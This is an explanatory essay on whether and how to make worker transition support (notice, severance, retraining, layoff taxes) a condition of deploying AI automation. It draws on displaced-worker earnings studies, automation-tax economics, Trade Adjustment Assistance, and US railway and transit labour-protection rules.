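# Making worker transition support a condition of deploying automation

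## What a transition obligation is and what losing a job costs

Some laws, bills and labour contracts let an employer replace workers with AI or other automation only if it gives those workers notice, pay, retraining or help in finding another job. In a hypothetical case, an insurer employs 400 claims staff at one site, with average pay of $60,000 a year and average service of eight years. It installs an AI system that eliminates 120 of those jobs and $7.2 million a year in wages. What, if anything, must the insurer do for those 120 people before or after the system goes live?

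### The obligation and its neighbours

A transition obligation is a deployer's duty to provide or fund notice, pay, retraining or placement for workers whose jobs an automated system removes. The deployer is the employer that uses the system, here the insurer, not the company that built it. The duty needs a trigger, which is an event that brings it into force, defined by thresholds and a test of cause.

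A tax on automation differs from a transition obligation because it falls on the machine or the gains from it, and the money goes to the treasury. If the invented insurer installed the same system and kept all 400 staff, it could still owe the tax but would owe nothing under a transition obligation.

Unemployment insurance pays people while they are out of work, whether the cause was automation, a recession or a lost contract. For the hardest-hit displaced workers in the US, it replaces about half of lost earnings during the roughly six months that benefits usually last, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 review by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. Most of the loss comes from lower pay in the next job, which unemployment insurance doesn't cover. A ban on dismissal would keep the 120 workers in their jobs. A transition obligation lets the insurer decide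 whether to dismiss them, but changes what dismissal costs and how fast it can happen.

Four bodies of evidence bear on how to write such a duty. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme that began in 1962 and lapsed in 2022, gave training and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The WARN Act, a US federal law of 1988, requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs and plant closures, and several states have their own versions. National laws in Germany, France and other European countries provide for social plans, which are packages of compensation and help for workers affected by a restructuring. Economists have also used payroll records to track displaced workers' earnings for years after a layoff. Very little of this evidence concerns AI. Much of it comes from factories, import competition and recessions, so a drafter has to check whether each finding also applies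 to a workplace such as a claims department.

### Measuring the loss

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the job itself has gone. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. From 2023 through 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs in this way. By January 2026, about 66% had work again, 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the labour force.

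People who lose a job and find another can still earn much less than before. The classic evidence comes from *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which used the quarterly earnings that Pennsylvania employers reported to the state between 1974 and 1986. The study followed workers who left a firm between 1980 and 1986 after six or more years there, and included only those whose firm had shrunk by 30% or more from its 1970s peak. This restriction matters because payroll records do not show why a person left. A firm that lets one worker go may have chosen its weakest performer, whose pay would have lagged anyway. When a firm sheds a third of its staff, most of those who leave do so because their jobs were cut.

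The comparison group was long-serving workers who stayed with one employer throughout. Workers who left in the last quarter of 1981 earned $2,108 less in 1986 than their annual average for 1974–79. Over the same period, the stayers' annual pay rose by $3,095. If the displaced workers' pay would otherwise have risen by the same amount, their loss was the sum of the two, $5,203 a year. A simple before-and-after comparison misses more than half of that loss.

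The full model does this for every quarter and every group of leavers at once:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + x_{it}\beta + \sum_{k \geq -20} \delta_k D^k_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s earnings in quarter $t$. $\alpha_i$ accounts for that worker's permanent characteristics, $\gamma_t$ accounts for the general state of the economy, $x_{it}$ covers age and sex, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. $D^k_{it}$ equals 1 if the worker was laid off $k$ quarters before quarter $t$ (a negative $k$ means the layoff is still to come). Each $\delta_k$ is the effect of the layoff on earnings $k$ quarters after it.

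Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff. In the first year after it, earnings were below the expected level by 40% of former pay. In the fifth year the gap was still 27%, with little sign of recovery after year three. The present value of the loss was about $50,000 over the nine years observed, or about $80,000 if the loss lasted until retirement. The workers had been earning about $24,500 a year, so they lost between two and a little over three years' pay. Unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of the $80,000 loss.

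The estimate may be too low because Jacobson and colleagues excluded the roughly one-quarter of leavers who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania, some of whom were surely jobless. Counting them all as having earned nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the estimated loss. But the estimate may be too high because it compares leavers with workers who kept one job throughout a deep recession. Comparing them instead with workers who stayed at the same shrinking firms reduces the estimated loss by a fifth.

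A more recent US estimate is smaller. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) applied the same method to Washington State workers with at least six years' tenure who lost their jobs in 2008–2010. Five years later, these workers earned 16% less than the comparison group. Washington employers also report hours, so the loss can be split between fewer hours and lower hourly wages. In the first year nearly all of it came from fewer hours, but by the fifth year lower hourly wages made up 55%. The Washington workers are more like claims-office staff than the Pennsylvania workers were. Three quarters of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania came from manufacturing, while 41% of those in Washington came from a group of industries that includes finance, insurance, information and professional services.

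Losing a job costs some workers far more than others. In *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) built a separate comparison for each worker who lost a job when a West German firm closed between 2000 and 2005. The most common result was a loss over five years equal to three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers gained. A minority with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average loss. These workers switched industries and regions about as often as those who did well, but they did so later and after long spells without stable work.

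Hanushek and colleagues doubt that a law could pick those people out in advance, since workers from the same firm, in the same role and with similar backgrounds, fared very differently. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), a study of Swedish closures, had more success with prediction. It used data from other closures to rank the workers in each closing workplace by predicted loss. Actual short-run losses averaged 12% in the least vulnerable tenth and 40% in the most vulnerable. In a later version of the same paper, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) report that the largest losses fall on people who were already vulnerable. The Swedish results can be consistent with Hanushek's, because a ranking may sort groups well and still leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. For the invented insurer, this means that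 an equal payment to all 120 would overcompensate some and leave others far short.

The harm from losing a job also goes beyond lost income. Lachowska and colleagues cite research that links displacement to poorer health, higher mortality and harm to the workers' children.

### Why longer service means a bigger loss

In their 2005 review, Jacobson and colleagues grouped Washington State workers who claimed unemployment benefits in 1991 by how long they had held their last job. Four years after losing that job, workers with roughly one and a half to three years' tenure earned about 10% less than before. Those with three to six years earned 23% less, and those with more than six earned about 30% less. Outside manufacturing, the longest-tenure group earned about 20% less.

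Workers who lose a job may earn less in the next one partly because some of their skills are valuable to only one employer. A claims handler with eight years' service knows the insurer's policies, its files and whom to ring about a doubtful invoice, but most of that knowledge is of little use to a rival. Many companies also hire at the bottom and fill better posts from within, so a senior handler who moves may have to start again near entry level.

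Using the Washington data, the journal version of *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* attributes only 17% of long-serving workers' losses to the old employer's pay premium, the extra pay that came from having a generous employer. About 70% of the displaced workers moved to firms with the same or a higher premium, and their wages still fell substantially. This suggests that they lost skills or a good fit with their job. Whether retraining can replace either is a separate question.

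### The loss for one claims handler

Applied to the invented claims handler on $60,000, the estimates spread widely.

| Estimate | Loss in year five | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues (1993), all industries | $16,100 | about $100,000 |
| Lachowska and colleagues | $9,600 | at least $48,000 |
| Jacobson and colleagues (1993), finance, insurance and real estate | $2,100 | about $32,000 |
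| Hanushek and colleagues, most common outcome | no figure | $15,000 |

The five-year totals are rough estimates. For Pennsylvania, they assume that losses changed at a steady rate between the first and fifth years. For Washington, the total is the fifth-year loss times five, which is too low because losses were larger in the earlier years.

The third row is the only one about the insurer's own line of business. Pennsylvanians who had worked in finance, insurance and real estate had earnings losses of only 3.5% after five years. The 2005 review reports that older survey research also found smaller losses among white-collar workers, about half those of blue-collar workers. Another concern is that losses measured at distressed firms may not apply to the invented insurer, which is automating, not failing. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), people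 who left firms without mass layoffs recovered within three to five years. But that group probably includes many who quit by choice, so their recovery is weaker evidence than it seems about people whose posts disappear.

The 3.5% figure still looks too low for 2026. It rests on 183 workers, and the study suggests that they found similar jobs easily because their industries were growing. Insurers, by contrast, announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, the most in any month on record, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The Washington workers' losses, on the other hand, may overstate what workers would lose in 2026, because they lost their jobs in a deep recession, whereas US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Losses also depend heavily on local conditions. The Pennsylvania study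 put the fifth-year loss at 34% for people who lost jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982 and 19% for those who lost jobs in Philadelphia in 1985.

The Washington figure of about $9,600 per worker a year, or $48,000 over five years, is therefore a reasonable working estimate, though not a forecast. For all 120 people, the five-year loss is roughly $5.8 million. The hypothetical insurer saves that much in wages in about ten months, before the cost of the system. The total overstates the loss for handlers with less than six years' service, whom the main estimates exclude. There could be many of them even with an average tenure of eight years.

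### Job cuts and exposed workers in late 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells job-search help for laid-off staff, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts through November 2026, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Blumenfeld puts total cuts at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier, so AI's share rose from under 5% to 21%. In November alone, employers attributed 28% of cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions.

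These are announcements, and some come years before any layoff. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, for example, has an end date of 2030. The explanations are also the employers' own and may not be true. If they are accurate, an obligation limited to AI would have missed about four in five of the year's announced cuts.

The workers most exposed to AI may not be the ones hit hardest by losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on exposure and "adaptive capacity". Their exposure measure estimates how many of a job's tasks a GPT-4-class language model could help with substantially. Such models are now old, so the measure probably understates exposure. Their measure of adaptive capacity averages workers' liquid savings, how well their skills transfer to other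 occupations, how dense their local labour markets are, and how many of them are 55 or older.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, typically jobs such as software developer and financial manager. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). An abstract of the study that covers 300 occupations puts this low-capacity group at 3.3 million. Because the two counts differ by nearly a factor of two, they are a weak basis for a budget, though both versions find the same kinds of jobs at risk.

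The US has about 229,000 insurance claims and policy processing clerks. They score 54% on exposure and are at the 30th percentile for adaptive capacity, which means about 70% of American workers are in occupations better placed to cope with a layoff. The clerks fall just outside the 6.1 million, but their percentile may overstate how well they would cope. Manning and colleagues caution that the index works best when one worker loses a job and related occupations hold steady, and a claims handler let go while other insurers are making record cuts is not in that position.

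## Deciding whether the employer that automates should pay

The hypothetical insurer's 120 displaced claims handlers stand to lose roughly $5.8 million in total. The insurer could cover that loss, but taxpayers could support the handlers instead, and a charge on the insurer might fall on its remaining staff, its customers or the people it would otherwise have hired. The arguments for charging the insurer concern the costs that layoffs impose on others, the speed of automation, and what the people who gain from a change owe to those who lose.

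### What a layoff costs everyone else

When the insurer dismisses a handler, the state pays the unemployment benefits. An employer that bears none of this cost will dismiss some people whose work is still worth more than anything they would do instead. *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection* (Blanchard and Tirole, 2006) works out what the employer should pay. In the model, a firm hires a worker at an agreed wage and then learns how much the worker will produce. Workers dislike risk, firms don't mind it, and only the firm knows the worker's output. The firm keeps the worker if output is at least

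$$\bar{y} = w + \tau - f$$

The wage is $w$, $\tau$ is a payroll tax on each employed worker, and $f$ is a layoff tax, which the employer pays to the state for each dismissal. The value to the worker of being out of this job is $b$, and $\mu$ is the unemployment benefit. Full insurance means that workers are equally well off with or without the job, so $w = b + \mu$. Efficiency means that $\bar{y}$, the output below which the firm dismisses a worker, equals $b$. Together these conditions give $f = \mu + \tau$. The taxes must also exactly cover the benefits, which is possible only if $\tau$ is zero, so the layoff tax equals the benefit.

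Suppose, for illustration, that a handler earns $60,000 a year, the handler's time outside the job is worth $40,000, and the benefit is $20,000. With the AI system in place, the handler still produces $50,000 a year. Without a layoff tax, the insurer saves $10,000 by dismissing the handler, but the economy loses $50,000 of output and gains only $40,000. With a $20,000 layoff tax, the insurer keeps the handler. If the AI system cuts the handler's output to $30,000, the insurer pays the tax and dismisses the handler, which is the right outcome because the handler's time is now worth more outside the job.

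When Blanchard and Tirole wrote, every European country financed unemployment benefits from payroll taxes. They think this gives firms the wrong incentive, because dismissing a worker costs the firm nothing extra, while the tax makes every worker it keeps more expensive. US states come closer to their model through experience rating, which raises an employer's contributions when more of its former workers claim benefits.

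The charge would be modest for the invented insurer. If benefits replace half of pay for six months, the state pays at most $15,000 per handler, or $1.8 million for all 120. The insurer saves that much in wages in three months. The state may already recover some of the benefit cost through experience rating.

But $15,000 is well short of the $48,000 that a handler might lose over five years. In the basic model the benefit makes up the worker's whole loss, and real benefits don't. Blanchard and Tirole also consider workers who suffer in ways that money doesn't repair. The tax then becomes

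$$f = \mu + \frac{B}{U'(w)}$$

where $B$ is the distress of being unemployed and dividing by $U'(w)$, the value to the worker of an extra dollar, converts it into money. They expect a similar result when the state deliberately keeps benefits low so that people look for work. In both cases the employer should pay more than the worker receives, which severance alone can't achieve, since every dollar of severance that leaves the firm reaches the worker.

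In this model, the tax is the same whether output falls below the threshold because of an AI system, a recession or a lost contract. The argument supports charging the insurer for laying people off, but it gives no reason to charge it more than a competitor that lays off 120 people because business is slow.

### Short cash, bargaining and hiring

Some employers can't afford the full tax. Blanchard and Tirole would then charge what the firm can pay and raise the rest through payroll taxes, accepting more layoffs than would be ideal. But if the firm pays the full rate until its money runs out, and it can pay for only 50 dismissals, the 51st is free. They report a result from Tirole's related work that charging a lower rate from the first dismissal is better. Firms might also deliberately keep assets out of the state's reach, so the state may have to demand collateral.

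These worries apply less to an employer that automates to save money. Blanchard and Tirole cite evidence that most layoffs happen at financially healthy firms, and they suggest lower rates for small firms rather than for all firms. The hypothetical insurer could pay out of its first year's savings.

The basic model fixes the wage at hiring. If workers can renegotiate later, a layoff tax strengthens the bargaining position of the 280 handlers who remain, because the insurer would have to pay the tax to replace them too. Better unemployment benefits also strengthen their position. Part of the money meant to protect people who lose their jobs therefore goes to higher pay for those who keep them. Blanchard and Tirole find that, when wages can be renegotiated, the best layoff tax is lower than the unemployment benefit, though they still use a tax equal to the benefit as their benchmark.

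A layoff tax can also hurt people who don't yet have a job. An employer that expects to automate claims work within a few years has a reason not to hire another claims clerk. If the state can identify the workers at risk, such as by age or experience, it can subsidise hiring them and leave the layoff tax unchanged. If it can't, a lower layoff tax protects their chances of being hired but allows some inefficient dismissals.

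Blanchard and Tirole don't claim to know how these corrections add up, and they consider their single-period model too simple to yield a recommended rate. They suspect, though they admit this is barely more than instinct, that the uninsured harm to workers matters a good deal and may justify a tax higher than the benefit.

### Whether firms automate too fast

A drafter who wants to charge automating employers more than others needs some reason to think that firms automate too much or too quickly. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds one in workers' inability to borrow. A handler who loses a $60,000 job may expect pay to rise again after a spell of unemployment or retraining. Until then the handler would like to borrow against future pay, but lenders seldom allow it, so a dollar in the first year is worth much more to the handler than a dollar later. The insurer, however,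 weighs present and future profits at the market interest rate and does not consider how short of cash its former staff are.

If firms automated more slowly, displaced workers would lose less income in the years when they most need it. Beraja and Zorzi show that this can justify a tax on automation even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. This argument holds only if workers take time to move between occupations and the government can't give them enough money to make borrowing unnecessary.

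They then fit a fuller model to US data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, reaches 6.5% to 7% after a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. A 2022 draft put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model is built.

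The published estimate holds up when automation equipment wears out faster, as AI software might, with a gain of 0.19%. In numerical experiments, Beraja and Zorzi also found that the gain is larger when wages in automated and other occupations diverge faster than in the historical data. The case for slowing AI down is therefore stronger if it displaces people over a few years instead of a few decades.

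They suggest that firms could pay severance or higher payroll taxes after automation layoffs instead of the tax. Severance seems to fit the problem they describe better, because it gives workers cash when they can't borrow. The tax on the AI system helps a handler only by delaying the system. Their calculations don't include severance, but they do compare the tax with government wage supplements, and find that an average worker in an automated occupation would need about $19,000 in supplements to gain as much as from the tax.

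*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that the tax system encourages employers to automate. According to *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, the study put the effective tax rate on labour at 25% over 40 years, while the rate on capital fell from 15% in the 1990s to about 5% more recently. Brookings, which published the study, puts the labour rate above 28.5% in its summary, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*. With this gap, a machine can be cheaper than a worker after tax even if it's no better at the job. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best mix of taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points.

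That mix would also bring automation to its best level, with no special tax. They recommend an automation tax only if governments can't adopt the mix and settle for smaller reforms, which would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. The tax would then help because the last tasks a firm chooses to automate save it very little but still displace people. The Tax Foundation objects that this ignores the useful things people do once a machine has taken over a task. The objection applies to the insurer if its system settles claims much faster and more accurately, which benefits others, but not if the system only matches the handlers at a slightly lower price.

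Other economists support a robot tax because it redistributes income. Income tax is the same for a handler whose skills have lost value as for anyone else on the same pay, but a tax on robots raises the wages of the people whom robots replace. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) derive the best rate from measured effects on wages. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports their final range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, down from 3.78% to 6.42% in an April 2022 draft. Costinot and Werning also show that the best rate may fall as machines improve, even while inequality rises. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) would keep the tax only until today's routine workers retire. It is too late for those workers to change occupation, but younger people can choose their skills with automation in mind.

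Suppose that the invented insurer buys its AI system for $5 million, another made-up figure. The theories imply very different charges.

| Basis of the charge | Total | Per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff tax equal to benefits (Blanchard and Tirole) | up to $1.8 million | up to $15,000 |
| 5% to 7% of the system's price (Beraja and Zorzi) | $250,000–$350,000 | $2,100–$2,900 |
| 1% to 3.7% of the system's price (Costinot and Werning) | $50,000–$185,000 | $400–$1,500 |

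Most of the justified charge thus comes from the layoff and very little from the use of AI. The two lower rows could be wrong for AI, since Costinot and Werning use evidence on robots and Beraja and Zorzi use decades of gradual change. Whether the best policy raises or lowers the tax is also open to dispute. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models the US economy and finds that workers do best if the government lowers capital taxes during the transition, although they gain only 0.7% while entrepreneurs gain 21.6%.

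### What winners owe losers

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs and compensate those who lose, leaving nobody worse off. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the thinking behind Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to this idea. The same reasoning applies to automation, since the insurer saves more than its workers lose.

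But the insurer may not keep those savings. The company that built the system takes a share through its price, and competition may pass much of the rest to policyholders as lower premiums. Kaldor's principle calls for a tax on all of these winners. The insurer is the easiest to find, and it can recover some of the charge by raising premiums or bargaining harder over the system's price, but charging it at best approximates a tax on the whole group.

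A more direct reason to make the insurer pay is that it is responsible for the change. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, note that TAA originally compensated workers for tariff cuts the government had made. In their view, workers have a stronger claim to special treatment when someone caused a change than when someone merely failed to prevent it. By that reasoning, the insurer owes its handlers something because it decided to replace them. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the tax code, the government encouraged that decision and shares the responsibility.

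Compensation may also persuade people to accept a change they would otherwise fight. Aho and Bayard consider this the best argument for a programme tied to one cause of job loss. Groups that expect to lose from a change can block it even if it would benefit the country. TAA helped soften workers' opposition to the trade talks that Congress authorised in 1962 and 1974.

Studies that Leibenluft reviews give this some support. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the incumbent party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where more workers had been refused TAA. Using 25 years of data, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found fewer requests for tariff protection from counties with a stronger record of successful TAA petitions. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You linked higher TAA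 approval rates to a modestly lower vote share for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primary and general election.

These are comparisons between places, and counties where more petitions succeed may differ in other ways. Margalit ruled out one alternative explanation, that officials had refused more applications in counties that already leaned Democratic. A bigger problem for a transition obligation is that TAA was public money, and nobody has shown that severance from an employer calms voters in the same way. The insurer also doesn't usually need anyone's consent to install software. The argument is strongest where workers can stop the change, through a union contract or by persuading a legislature to restrict AI.

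Promised help can also cause resentment. By the 1970s, unions were calling TAA "burial insurance", meaning a small payment in place of real job protection.

### Support for every displaced worker

The rival view is that the public should pay to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. Suppose the hypothetical insurer uses its savings to cut premiums, and a competitor without AI loses customers and lays off its own claims staff. Those workers lose just as much, and AI caused their loss too, but their employer would owe them nothing under a transition obligation limited to automation because it did not automate.

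The evidence gives little reason to favor some displaced workers over others based on why they lost their jobs. Aho and Bayard found that people on Trade Adjustment Assistance were much like other unemployed people in occupation and background, and generally did not have larger earnings losses. Leibenluft notes that trade did some unusual damage because it hit particular places so hard, but sees no justification for giving a well-paid professional displaced by AI far more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

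Tests of what caused a job loss also exclude people who should qualify. Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, while TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. Leibenluft attributes much of this failure to officials' fear of helping the wrong people. AI makes the cause of a job loss even harder to identify, because it can change almost any job and employers often adopt it alongside other cuts.

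One argument for public funding is that if lower prices spread the gains from automation across the population, broad taxes collect from the people who benefit better than a charge on one employer does. Public funding also gives workers at a bankrupt firm the same help as workers at a rich one, and companies have less reason to avoid hiring when a dismissal costs them nothing extra. Leibenluft would make most support universal and add extra help for unusual harm, but leaves room for taxes on those who profit most from AI.

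President Nixon proposed something similar in 1973. "All displaced workers are entitled to adequate assistance while they seek new employment," he told Congress in his *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Trade Reform Legislation*. He wanted federal minimum standards for state unemployment benefits that treated workers equally regardless of why they had lost their jobs. But his trade bill kept job training, job-search allowances and relocation help as permanent extra benefits for workers displaced by imports. The following year, Congress widened Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) instead of replacing it. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, took a middle position in 2019 when it proposed opening TAA to people who lose jobs to trade, technology or major changes in government policy. Officials would check technology claims against a list of affected occupations.

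The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026, would revive federal minimum standards. It is one of a series of recent bills on AI and job loss, many of which focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Act would bring more workers into unemployment insurance and create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the system, such as gig workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26.

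With unemployment at 4.1% in October, the invented insurer's handlers would be far from qualifying for the 52 weeks. They might instead get Transition Wages, a separate part of the bill that offers up to 26 extra weeks of support during retraining. But it covers only people displaced by technological change, so someone would have to establish why each worker lost their job, which universal support is meant to avoid. A companion proposal would tax data-centre operators and withdraw some of their tax breaks, partly to raise money for workers. Blake reports that the bill may be unlikely to pass without Republican support, since Democrats lacked a Senate majority when Wyden introduced it.

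### Universal benefits with a charge on layoffs

The case for universal support is much stronger on who should receive help than on who should pay. If general revenue covers the whole cost, the insurer can dismiss 120 people and leave others to pay for their support, the problem Blanchard and Tirole set out to solve. Wyden's data-centre tax wouldn't change that, because the insurer would owe the same whether it dismissed the handlers or found them other work.

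A layoff tax is compatible with universal benefits. The state can pay every displaced worker on the same terms and recover the cost from whichever employer made the layoff, using general revenue when that employer can't pay. Officials don't need to decide whether AI caused the layoff. A drafter who wants to charge automating employers more can add a surcharge, but the models of excessive automation support only a small one. A large surcharge would have to be justified by fairness or by the need to win consent.

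Even with universal benefits, only the employer can warn workers early. The insurer knows months before any public agency which 120 posts it will cut. Leibenluft wants help to begin when the risk of a layoff becomes high, and would give firms stronger incentives to warn workers earlier than the WARN Act requires.

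## Choosing what to attach the condition to

A condition on automation works only if someone can withhold something from an employer that ignores it. A regulator can refuse an approval, a government can hold back money, a union can refuse to change a contract, and a court can rule a dismissal unlawful. The choice among these determines which employers the condition covers, how early it takes effect, and who can delay the automation. A delay may cost an employer more than the support payments do.

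### A regulator's approval

US railways have long needed federal approval to merge. In 1933 Congress encouraged them to combine their operations, but forbade them from using this to cut staff below the May 1933 level. This defeated much of the purpose, since a merged railway usually needs fewer people. President Roosevelt told the railways and unions to agree on something better, and a senator's bill would have imposed protection by law if they didn't. They signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement in May 1936, as the union lawyer Griffin (2017) recounts in *The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections*.

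Twenty of the 21 national rail unions signed the agreement, as did railways with about 85% of the country's track mileage, according to the appeals court ruling in *New York Dock Railway v. United States* (Waterman, 1979). A railway had to give 90 days' notice of a merger and use that time to negotiate with the unions over who would get which job. If they couldn't agree, either side could go to binding arbitration. Workers who lost their jobs received 60% of their former pay for up to five years, depending on length of service, or could resign and take a lump sum of up to a year's pay. Those moved to a worse-paid job received the difference for up to five years. The railway also paid moving costs and made up any loss on the sale of a worker's house.

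The agreement covered only job losses caused solely by joint action by two or more railways. It did not cover a 1937 plan to lease one part of the bankrupt Rock Island system to another, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the railway regulator, imposed the same terms as a condition of approval. The lease would eliminate 49 jobs and transfer 20 more. Over five years, the Commission expected protection to cost $290,000 and the lease to save at least $500,000, so the companies would keep about two-fifths of the gain. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1939, and Congress made such protection compulsory in 1940.

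The 1940 law counted its four years of protection from the date of the regulator's order, a flaw that a drafter could easily repeat. A railway that waited a year before cutting jobs owed workers only three years of protection. A new passenger terminal in New Orleans was expected to take up to five years to finish, which would have left some workers with no protection. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that four years was a minimum, the regulator lengthened the protection. The terms written in 1971 for Amtrak, the new national passenger railway, counted protection from the date each worker lost a job. Workers received their full former earnings for up to six years, with increases to match later pay rises.

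In 1979 the Commission combined the most generous terms from the earlier sets when it approved a merger of two small railways in New York harbour. Under these New York Dock conditions, workers get up to six years of income protection, 90 days' notice and a right to binding arbitration. The railway can't carry out the merger until a negotiated or arbitrated agreement on staffing is in place. In a dispute over cause, the worker only has to identify the merger and the relevant facts. The railway must then prove that something else was responsible.

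The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) uses the same six-year limit in its conditions for federal rail grants, and protects no one for longer than they had worked for the railway. On those terms, an invented claims handler with eight years' service could receive $360,000. If all 120 handlers qualified for the maximum and none ever found work, the insurer would owe $43.2 million, equal to the wages it saves in six years. But the Commission's conditions from 1944 onwards deducted whatever a worker earned elsewhere. With that deduction, and the working estimate that each handler loses $9,600 a year, the insurer would owe about $6.9 million, just under one year's savings. That difference would give the insurer a strong reason to help its former staff find good jobs quickly.

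The conditions didn't stop railways from merging. In 1995 the Commission approved Union Pacific's purchase of the Chicago and North Western on the standard terms, though Union Pacific expected to abolish 900 jobs and transfer about 800 workers, according to Easterbrook, the judge in a later dispute. The conditions also applied to office staff, so the railway CSX had to comply with them before it moved clerical customer-service work to a single centre in Florida in 1990, according to a court ruling published by FindLaw. In a 1981 case summarised by the rail union SMART (2000), an arbitrator ruled that workers who refused an available job at their own location, even with the other merged railway, could not claim the allowance or moving expenses.

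These records show entitlements and job counts, but not what the workers earned afterward. Griffin, who writes from the unions' side, also complains that railways later used the conditions to force changes to union contracts.

The regulator considered what an employer could afford. From the 1940s it generally required no allowances when a failing railway abandoned a line, but it did require them when a healthy one closed a line to save money. The invented insurer resembles the healthy railway, but the New York Dock conditions would not have covered it, because it is installing software, not merging. Unions had to bargain for protection from changes like that. A contract for railway repair workers, published by the machinists' union IAM (2006), extends some of the 1936 benefits to people left worse off by specified changes in operations.

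### Public money

In 1964 Congress began to subsidise city transit systems, many of them failing private companies that public agencies were taking over. Section 13(c) of the Urban Mass Transportation Act made the money conditional on "fair and equitable" protection for workers, partly out of concern that new technology bought with the subsidies would reduce the need for labour. GAO's *Transit Labor Arrangements* (2001), a study by Congress's audit office, describes the process. A transit agency applies for a grant, and the Department of Labor sends the proposed protections to the agency and its unions. If someone raises a valid objection, the two sides negotiate, and if they cannot agree, the Department decides. The agency receives the money only after the Department certifies the terms, and the Department allows no waivers.

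The protections must cover existing contract rights, collective bargaining, retraining and priority in rehiring, and must keep individual workers from ending up in a worse position. A worker who is harmed can file a claim, which usually goes to binding arbitration if the parties can't settle it.

By 1982, members of Congress had told GAO that the law was reportedly among the most costly and intrusive federal laws. The 2001 survey, which 92 of the 105 largest transit agencies answered, found little sign of large payouts. Eighty agencies had received no claims in five years. Eight had claims that ended in a settlement or a ruling, and they paid an average of $188,067 each, or about $1.5 million in total. But some 84% of the agencies had more staff than five years earlier, so they could install labour-saving equipment without dismissing anyone.

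Delay was the more common complaint. Some 57% of agencies reported that section 13(c) had held up a grant, though only 29% were dissatisfied with the Department of Labor's speed. The problem looks smaller in administrative records. According to GAO's *Transit Grants*, the Department certified 93% of applications within 60 days between January 1996 and April 2000, and late cases most often began with an incomplete application. An official quoted by METRO Magazine credited guidelines issued in 1995 with speeding up certification. Before the guidelines, the Department certified about 85% of applications within 90 days.

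Agencies may also avoid changes that they expect unions to contest. In the 2001 survey, 85% said section 13(c) had no effect on their technology decisions. IFP, a US think tank, nevertheless says the section is why no older US metro has converted to trains without staff on board. The law doesn't define "fair and equitable", and certification has no binding deadline. IFP argues that this gives unions the upper hand, because a delay costs the agency money it needs but doesn't hurt the union.

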